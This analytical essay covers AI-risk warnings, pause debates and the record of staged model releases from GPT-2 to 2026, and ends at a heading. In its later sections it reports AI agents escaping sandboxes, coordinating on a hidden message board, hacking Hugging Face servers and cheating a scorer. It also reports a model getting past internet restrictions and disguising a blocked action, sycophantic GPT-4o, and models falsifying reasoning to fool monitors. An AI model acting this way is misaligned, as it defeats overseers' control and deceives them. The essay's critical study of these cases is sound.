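Safety rules usually follow accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, regulators change the rules, and later planes are safer. This approach relies on society surviving each accident and on the technology changing little before the new rules arrive. Human extinction would leave no one to write new rules, and rapid AI progress may make the rules outdated even after smaller disasters.

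Amodei argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates. He compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He worried that even the first policy responses of 2026 were at least a year behind.

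He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until the technology has become hard to manage. People who warn early accept that they will get some details wrong, but if they waited for certainty, there might be little left to decide.

The dilemma is less severe if small accidents come first. Amodei changed his mind partly because of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Defenders of gradual release expect more or less this kind of mild failure to teach people about a worse one, although these agents were being tested and weren't in public use. But the damage alone didn't show that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. Somebody had to say so, and Amodei thought such a swarm might be six to twelve months away. People outside the industry may not learn much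 from a small accident without a public warning.

### From "little sense" to slowing down

Public warnings and the requests that accompany them have become more specific since 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei signed the extinction statement two months later, but he has since written that slowing down made little sense at the time.

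Amodei saw little point in a pause because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous AI would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He could hold this view and still believe that AI might one day cause extinction.

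On 26 January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). It covers AI systems that act against human wishes, people who use AI to kill or seize power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. Amodei hoped to "jolt people awake", but stressed that he might be wrong. He also criticised some of those who had warned of AI risks in 2023 and 2024 for sensational, quasi-religious language, which he thought had made a backlash inevitable.

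His proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, controls on chip exports to autocracies, and stronger rules only if stronger evidence appeared. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw a path only to a "slight moderation", in which the democracies would use export controls to gain a few years' lead and use some of that time to develop the technology more carefully.

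By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He pointed to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos and wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He now proposed regulation modeled on the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He did not ask for controls like those on nuclear materials, though he thought AI might need them relatively soon.

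In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He refused to treat it as one company's failure because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

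He also had a new answer to his old question about what to do with the time, which was to study current models. He called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails, and thought even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

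This explains why a slowdown became useful better than it explains why one became possible. In January he had objected that rivals and autocracies would carry on, and they were all still there in September. Part of his answer is that the companies would slow down together, so none would lose its commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. He must also have come to see carrying on as more dangerous. The change is at least consistent with what he wrote in January, that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger might warrant much more significant action.

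### Warning and building at once

Amodei concludes from all this that Anthropic should go on building, which many listeners find strange. He defends this conclusion by appealing to the race to the top, and his November essay describes how he thinks it works. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help society oversee the industry. It also competes for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

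He insists that this is not a plan to rush out a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. But he admits to a tension, because the leading company can do more to push the others to improve but also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026) bases his objection on that admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and its rivals respond by joining both races. This might be worthwhile if the practices at the top were good enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are "still woefully inadequate", so the world gets a faster race with precautions that won't be enough. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can to some extent, but says the effect is weaker.

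Amodei's main answer is Anthropic's record. He says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that this record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He likes the recruiting mechanism but worries slightly that candidates who want to fit in may praise whatever Anthropic wants praised.

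Another limit of the race to the top is that it gives Anthropic's rivals little reason to slow down, though it may well explain why they publish more about safety. A rival can copy a published safety test or a risk report and still release its next model on time. Copying a decision to slow down means giving something up, and the company that copies it last gains the most. Competition for staff and reputation should therefore spread precautions that require little sacrifice much better than those that require a lot. Amodei more or less accepts this when he asks for coordination and government support to set the pace.

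### Does an honest warning mean stopping?

Others think that people who believe the warnings should stop building AI. Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two employees who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about what they should do about it.

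In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a careful company would be no better than a careless one, and competition between companies to be safer would not prevent the disaster. They want governments to agree to stop all work toward superintelligence, because if only one company withdrew, the others would continue.

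Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. He says it assumes an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives, which developers can shape. Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence with a hundred goals would have no more use for people than one whose only goal was making paperclips, unless the hundred included human welfare in the right way. If Yudkowsky is right, careful developers can't do much to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks they can, and has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and MIRI therefore agree that a company would be obliged to stop if it believed the danger was great enough, but they disagree about how much danger the evidence shows.

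Many people hold a view somewhere between these, and in late 2026 they argued at length about what it implied. The blogger Scott Alexander began the argument by attacking a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that worried companies must stop and worried employees must quit, whatever their competitors do. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would most like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In his view, much of humanity's chance then depends on the more careful companies staying ahead and using their lead for safety, and would be lost if they withdrew. Decker makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that precautions take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and take more risks.

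Some invented numbers make their disagreement clearer. Suppose a careful company would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached superintelligence first, a careless rival would have a 20 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful company quits, the rival wins and the risk rises to 20 per cent, so staying in the race lowers the risk by five percentage points. But if the careful company's presence also speeds up the race, and the lost time for safety work adds five points to the risk whoever wins, staying has no net benefit. Alexander's argument works only if speeding up the race adds less risk than the careful company's participation removes. Mowshowitz agrees that Alexander is right to plan for a world without a pause. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good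 reason" to continue, and that reasonable versions of stopping probably help even if the race goes on.

Some critics consider this kind of calculation irrelevant. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, when the only sane choice, in his view, was to stop the car. He revised the 50 to 85 after Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Häggström calculated that these waits would give humanity 84 extra days, assuming six more generations of models before the company loses control. Amodei wants longer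 waits, but Häggström objects that he won't adopt them until his competitors do.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that every side can use Alexander's reasoning. The more jingoistic American technologists, he notes, also think they are the good guys and must build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He thinks the two plans differ greatly in tone but almost not at all in what they would do. He prefers a rule that would make the world better if everybody followed it, and "we are the careful ones, so we should hurry" isn't one. Amodei also explicitly denies following this plan, so people who defend Anthropic on Alexander's grounds are defending it for something it says it doesn't do.

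*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one.

Perhaps the most useful proposal is an intermediate one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop its capability research alone and announce that it will resume if nobody follows. Its researchers would move to alignment and to improving existing products, so the company wouldn't have to fire them or stop earning. Irving thinks this also has an advantage over asking companies to promise to pause if others do, because such a promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. Pausing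 first would risk some of the company's lead, but it would test the belief that the others will carry on regardless, which companies now mostly just assert.

Someone can honestly warn that a technology is very dangerous and consistently keep building it if they believe that leaving it to others would be worse. But that belief needs its own evidence, and it is suspiciously convenient for people who earn their living by building the technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

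### Fatalism and panic

One objection to all public warnings is that frightened people might decide that nothing can help, or might lash out. Amodei takes both possibilities seriously. In January he described belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling, and in June he wrote that leaders must keep public concern from turning into "formless anger and violence".

Messages also lose their details as they spread. When Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to use force to uphold an international ban on advanced AI, even by bombing an illegal data centre, some people repeated it as a call for private violence. He had proposed something closer to the treaties on nuclear weapons.

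Grace thinks the fear of the public is overdone. She writes that some of the people around her picture the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that it would be unwise to wake. Her view and theirs are both impressions. Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, offer a small piece of evidence. The reactions that Huamani and the Associated Press described were political. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But the report came out only two days after the posts, which is too soon to detect despair.

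An experiment could test fairly directly whether warnings cause fatalism. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning, the same warning with a practical step they could take, or an unrelated text. Some months later, they would check whether the readers thought the outcome could still change, and whether they had written to a legislator, joined a group or given up on plans for the future. If people who read only the warning did less than those who read the unrelated text, the objection would hold for warnings alone. But if those also given a practical step did more, the remedy would be to change the warning rather than withhold it.

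Panic and violence are too rare for such an experiment to detect. Researchers would need dated records of threats and attacks on AI companies and their staff to see whether these rise more after prominent warnings than after other AI news, such as layoffs. Even a clear rise wouldn't quite settle whether to warn the public. If people have a right to know about a risk to their lives, the danger that a few will react violently hardly justifies keeping everyone else ignorant, though it is a reason to word warnings carefully and protect the staff.

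### Drawing more people into the race

The other objection is that a warning about AI's power also advertises it. Investors who hear that a technology may soon outperform every human expert may want to buy into it, and generals may see a reason to hurry. Amodei wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He meant this as an argument for democracies to lead and to coordinate, but someone asking the Chinese government for more funding could use the same comparison equally well.

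A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* claims that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". The commenter argues that the leading companies all began with safety in mind, that ChatGPT drew billions into AI research, and that a professor at Peking University had just urged China to go all in to beat the United States to AGI. The effect of ChatGPT is the easiest of these to believe, but ChatGPT was a product, so its effect counts against releasing models at least as much as against warning about them. The origin of the companies is better evidence for the commenter's claim, since Anthropic's founders did leave OpenAI to build a more safety-minded competitor, which added another frontier developer.

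Amodei's account of recruiting can also support the objection. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. If they would otherwise have worked on AI at another company, that reputation only changed where they worked, perhaps for the better. But any who would have become physicists or joined a university instead were new talent in the AI race. Surveying recruits about their other offers, and checking their answers against their actual applications, would give a rough idea of how many were in each group.

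Researchers could test whether warnings attract money to AI by comparing investment in frontier AI in the weeks after major warnings with investment after major releases, excluding cases where the two coincided. They would also need internal documents from investors and ministries, because a fund that invests in AI the week after an alarming essay may have decided to do so months before. If investors and officials mostly cite products, revenue and test scores in these documents, warnings have probably added little. If they cite the warnings themselves as proof of how powerful AI will be, then the warnings are helping to fund the technology they warn about.

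## What gradual releases have revealed about risk, from GPT-2 to 2026

Supporters of gradual release expect it to expose a model's dangers while those dangers are still small enough to fix. OpenAI has released models in steps since 2019, so this expectation can be checked against the record, although OpenAI wrote most of that record.

### GPT-2's four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs although it had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and published a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The main fear was disinformation, which a model like this could write quickly and cheaply. The EFF, an American digital rights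 group, left open whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without substantiating them.

OpenAI may not have planned four releases from the start. According to MIT Technology Review, it switched only in May from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release. Each new version had two to three times as many parameters as the one before.

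| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found text from the different model sizes. OpenAI said in November that the full model scored only slightly higher than the version already public, and that this made it more inclined to release the full model. This is about the clearest case on record of a company measuring something between two releases and using the result to decide on the next one.

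This way of deciding is also slightly dangerous. OpenAI compared the full model with the version it had already released, rather than with having no such model in circulation. A company that always does this, and keeps its steps small, can end up releasing something it would have refused to release in one go. In an earlier and less comforting Cornell result, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. In an August post releasing a language model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

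OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. In August it thought a detector would probably have to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. Its own detector, published with the full model in November, was right about 95 per cent of the time. If a model wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, and the detector was right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500, so about five in six of its flags would be false. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector wasn't good enough to use alone. It released the full model even though nine months of staged release had shown that detection was a long-term problem.

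Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

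Nine months without reported harm are hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent. It is also quite possible that some people misused it and nobody noticed, given how poor the detectors were. The absence of reported harm is good evidence of safety only if someone would probably have noticed the harm.

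Much of what OpenAI learned also didn't require a public release. Cornell, Middlebury and two other universities could study the full model under agreements with OpenAI before its public release. The public versions were better at showing what people would do with the model on their own. By that summer, for example, a developer had used GPT-2 to build a code-completion tool.

### Copies of GPT-2

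Holding back the full model also made sense only while nobody else could build it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding. Some of these groups were careful too. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar model. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible.

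Two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were not persuaded. They built their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and released the weights before OpenAI did. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. They also had to reconstruct the training data, and people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

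Other groups had released larger language models by November, so OpenAI's staged release was by then mostly practice. OpenAI still finished all four stages because it wanted to give the field a complete example of the process.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but will probably get the timing wrong. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20.

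### The misuse that GPT-3 attracted

OpenAI was better able to test its fears with GPT-3. It opened the model to a small group of outside developers in June 2020 but kept it on its own servers, where it could see how they used it. The company expected influence operations, in which a government or party uses fake posts to sway opinion. But *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies.

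OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a trial with longer texts and found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

Gradual release worked here roughly as its supporters describe. Real use corrected a mistaken forecast, and the mistakes did little harm. The figure of hundreds covers only the people OpenAI caught. OpenAI could catch them because they were using its servers, so the lesson doesn't apply to models with public weights.

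### Whether the caution was a mistake

In 2025 OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting history. He replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

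The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI gave malicious use as its reason at the time, then spent nine months studying propaganda, detection and bias, which would be an odd way to practise for the sudden arrival of AGI. The documents support him less if he means that OpenAI planned to release in increments from the first day, because it changed its position in May.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought that, under the new account, concerns counted as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and companies should otherwise "just keep shipping". He is right that the quiet outcome can't settle whether the caution was excessive. A driver who slows down near a school and meets no children hasn't made a mistake. Showing that OpenAI was too careful would require showing that the delay did more harm than the risk justified, and it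 seems to have done little. Some researchers waited a few months, two students duplicated a lot of work, and OpenAI lost no sales because it was giving the model away. A nine-month delay would be far more expensive for a company now, which is a reason to expect less caution in response to the same evidence.

In March 2025, other critics told Nolan that gradual release had limits. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said it works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute feared that harmful behaviour would reach the public before developers had fully dealt with it. This happened in April, when OpenAI released a small update of the kind Trager thought suitable for gradual release.

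### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Users reported that it supported outright delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to go with the hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Many of ChatGPT's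 500 million users must really have had eating disorders.

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The repair was fast because every copy of the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small scale in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares their reactions. The people with the new version seemed to like it. The laboratory tests looked good too, but none of them measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the A/B and laboratory results over their impression, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

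The small trial failed because people tend to like being flattered, so asking them whether they like a model is a bad way to discover that it flatters them. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect the same preference, and thought this had probably made the problem worse. User trials in general are much better at finding faults that annoy people than faults that people enjoy, and a model skilled at winning trust might do very well in them.

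OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it find what they miss. This is partly fair, since two days of wide use did reveal the problem, but a public release was a poor way to find it. The testers had already noticed something, and a test for sycophancy would not have been unusual. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for how its models should behave had a section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and said it would let bad behaviour block a release even when user ratings were good.

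### Stable Diffusion leaks

Stability AI had no such way to reverse its release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage in which researchers could apply to download the model's weights, with a public release to follow soon. Solaiman recorded that the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Users of the anonymous forum 4chan were soon making pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), and anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home.

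The early stage did reveal a real danger, and the full release followed five days later. The company may have ignored this evidence, but the leaked copy was already circulating, so holding back the official one would have protected few of the people in those pictures. The early stage failed because anyone who has the weights can pass them on. Developers can prevent this by keeping the weights on their own servers, although the weights could still be stolen.

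### A stage inside the company

In 2026 OpenAI tried a much smaller release stage, letting selected staff use a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry for long tasks under monitoring. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and report back when they met a barrier, but the company found that this one often kept looking for a way round, a tendency its tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI staff set the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post on a public website, and the model followed those. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside internet. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. They used it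 in a string of record-setting entries, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which gave credit for the method.

In this case the leak mostly helped the other contestants, but nobody could have undone a more harmful leak. The model's work reached the outside world even though the model had no outside users at that point.

Another time, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When an automated check blocked it, it disguised the attempt. OpenAI's safeguards checked actions one at a time, and in cases like this each action can look acceptable even though no one would have approved the whole sequence.

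OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. The replay was an imperfect test because the model doesn't do the same thing every time. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

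OpenAI wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It is better evidence for learning from use than the GPT-4o affair, because the company found the faults while few people were exposed to them and stopped to fix them. But a small number of staff were enough to find the faults. Exposing 500 million users to them would have done more damage, and it isn't obvious what more the company would have learned.

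OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most were meant to have no contact with each other or the internet, but they found ways to reach both. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got deep into OpenAI's own research systems.

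The agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating but thought the scorer might reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected, and the operation had no effect on their scores.

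Some agents refused to take part, and a few called the attack unethical in their reasoning. Others had similar doubts but dropped them once another agent told them to go ahead. A test of a handful of agents could therefore have included only the well-behaved ones.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of their surroundings unrelated to the task, and some earned rewards by cheating this way. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

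There had also been warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team saw such messages and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. In early July the agents overloaded the service they were using as a message board. OpenAI's security team repaired it, unintentionally wiping the messages. Those in charge of the repair didn't know what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had rebuilt the board.

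OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. Earlier, expert testers had also noticed a problem with GPT-4o, and the company launched it anyway. In both cases, someone inside the company saw part of the problem in time but either didn't tell the right people or couldn't persuade them. More release stages would give a company more chances to notice such problems, but wouldn't ensure that it acted on them.

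### Dangers that come before a release

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, so any plan for staging its public access would have been irrelevant. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release in stages, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

More generally, a model can act on the world long before it has customers. Developers first train it, often by letting it attempt huge numbers of tasks on real computers, then test it, and then use it inside the company. Staged release controls only who can use the model after these steps. If a model learns to cheat during training, a slow launch may reveal the habit, but only when the model cheats on customers' systems. If the habit leads the model to break out during a test, staged release can't prevent it, because the model hasn't been released yet.

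In July 2026, models seem to have posed more risk inside the laboratory than in wide release. ChatGPT had standing instructions, filters and automatic reviewers, which OpenAI left out of the hacking tests to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for the hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

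A successful public release is therefore evidence about a model together with its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about the same model without them, which is how a developer may test it and a thief would probably run it. Public users also tend to give models different tasks. Most of the trouble in July came from agents that put enormous effort into tasks they couldn't solve, and most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter will never put a model in that position.

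Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a conclusion more favourable to openness. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he says the incident proves that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and he wants defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. Better tools might well have helped his staff. But outsiders could not have learned about the research model from wide access to the products then on sale, and they didn't know it existed until OpenAI announced it on 21 July. OpenAI also gave about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But nearly all the records covered a single week, and the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. So it seems outsiders can scrutinise training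 and testing without anything being released, though in this case they did so only after the break-in.

The record may well understate how much harm public use prevents from small faults, because companies write long reports about disasters but seldom about the small faults that users find and engineers fix within a week. To show whether public use also helps with serious faults, developers would have to publish when each one first appeared, who first noticed it, and when somebody acted. The usual case for gradual release would look much stronger if most serious faults first appeared after release and were mild at that point. In the two most serious cases of 2026 that OpenAI has described in detail, the long-running model and the break-in, the trouble began while the model was still inside the company.

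### Models that may never come out

By November 2026, some of the people building the strongest models doubted there would be a public release to learn from. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, said that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

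The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of the staff agreed with them, so the two dozen people could be a worried minority. But they have direct knowledge that no outsider can get, and their account fits what OpenAI had already published about the break-in.

According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Critics of gradual release had long predicted that a clean record in use would stop being evidence of safety once models could deceive. These reports suggest that this may already have begun, in models the public has never used. If accurate, they also weaken OpenAI's internal method, which depends on seeing what the model is doing. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully",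 and that many existing safety schemes would then "go out the window".

Staff have debated whether the companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would prevent outsiders from misusing the models unless someone stole one, but it would do nothing about the kind of failure that occurred in July. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

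It would also end most of what the public can learn from gradual release. Companies might still sell the hidden models' output in products for science or business, and in a sense they had already begun to show it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Anybody can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that found it, but checking it doesn't tell them whether that model would try to break out of a test.

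## Claude Mythos: a restricted release with a public warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, warned the public that abilities like the model's could do severe damage, and gave it to about 50 organisations. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 with a warning seven years earlier, but the misuse it feared hardly appeared. Anthropic could point to flaws in software already in use. Its warning was also mostly about one ability of one model, so outsiders could check it, and by December they had done a fair amount of checking.

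In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that only the most skilled humans were still better than AI at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Over a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The makers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

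Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash of a document about the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. This let Anthropic commit to some of its claims before it was safe to prove them.

Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities, and that some might not use them safely. It said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, but did not mention extinction.

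### Who got access, and on what terms

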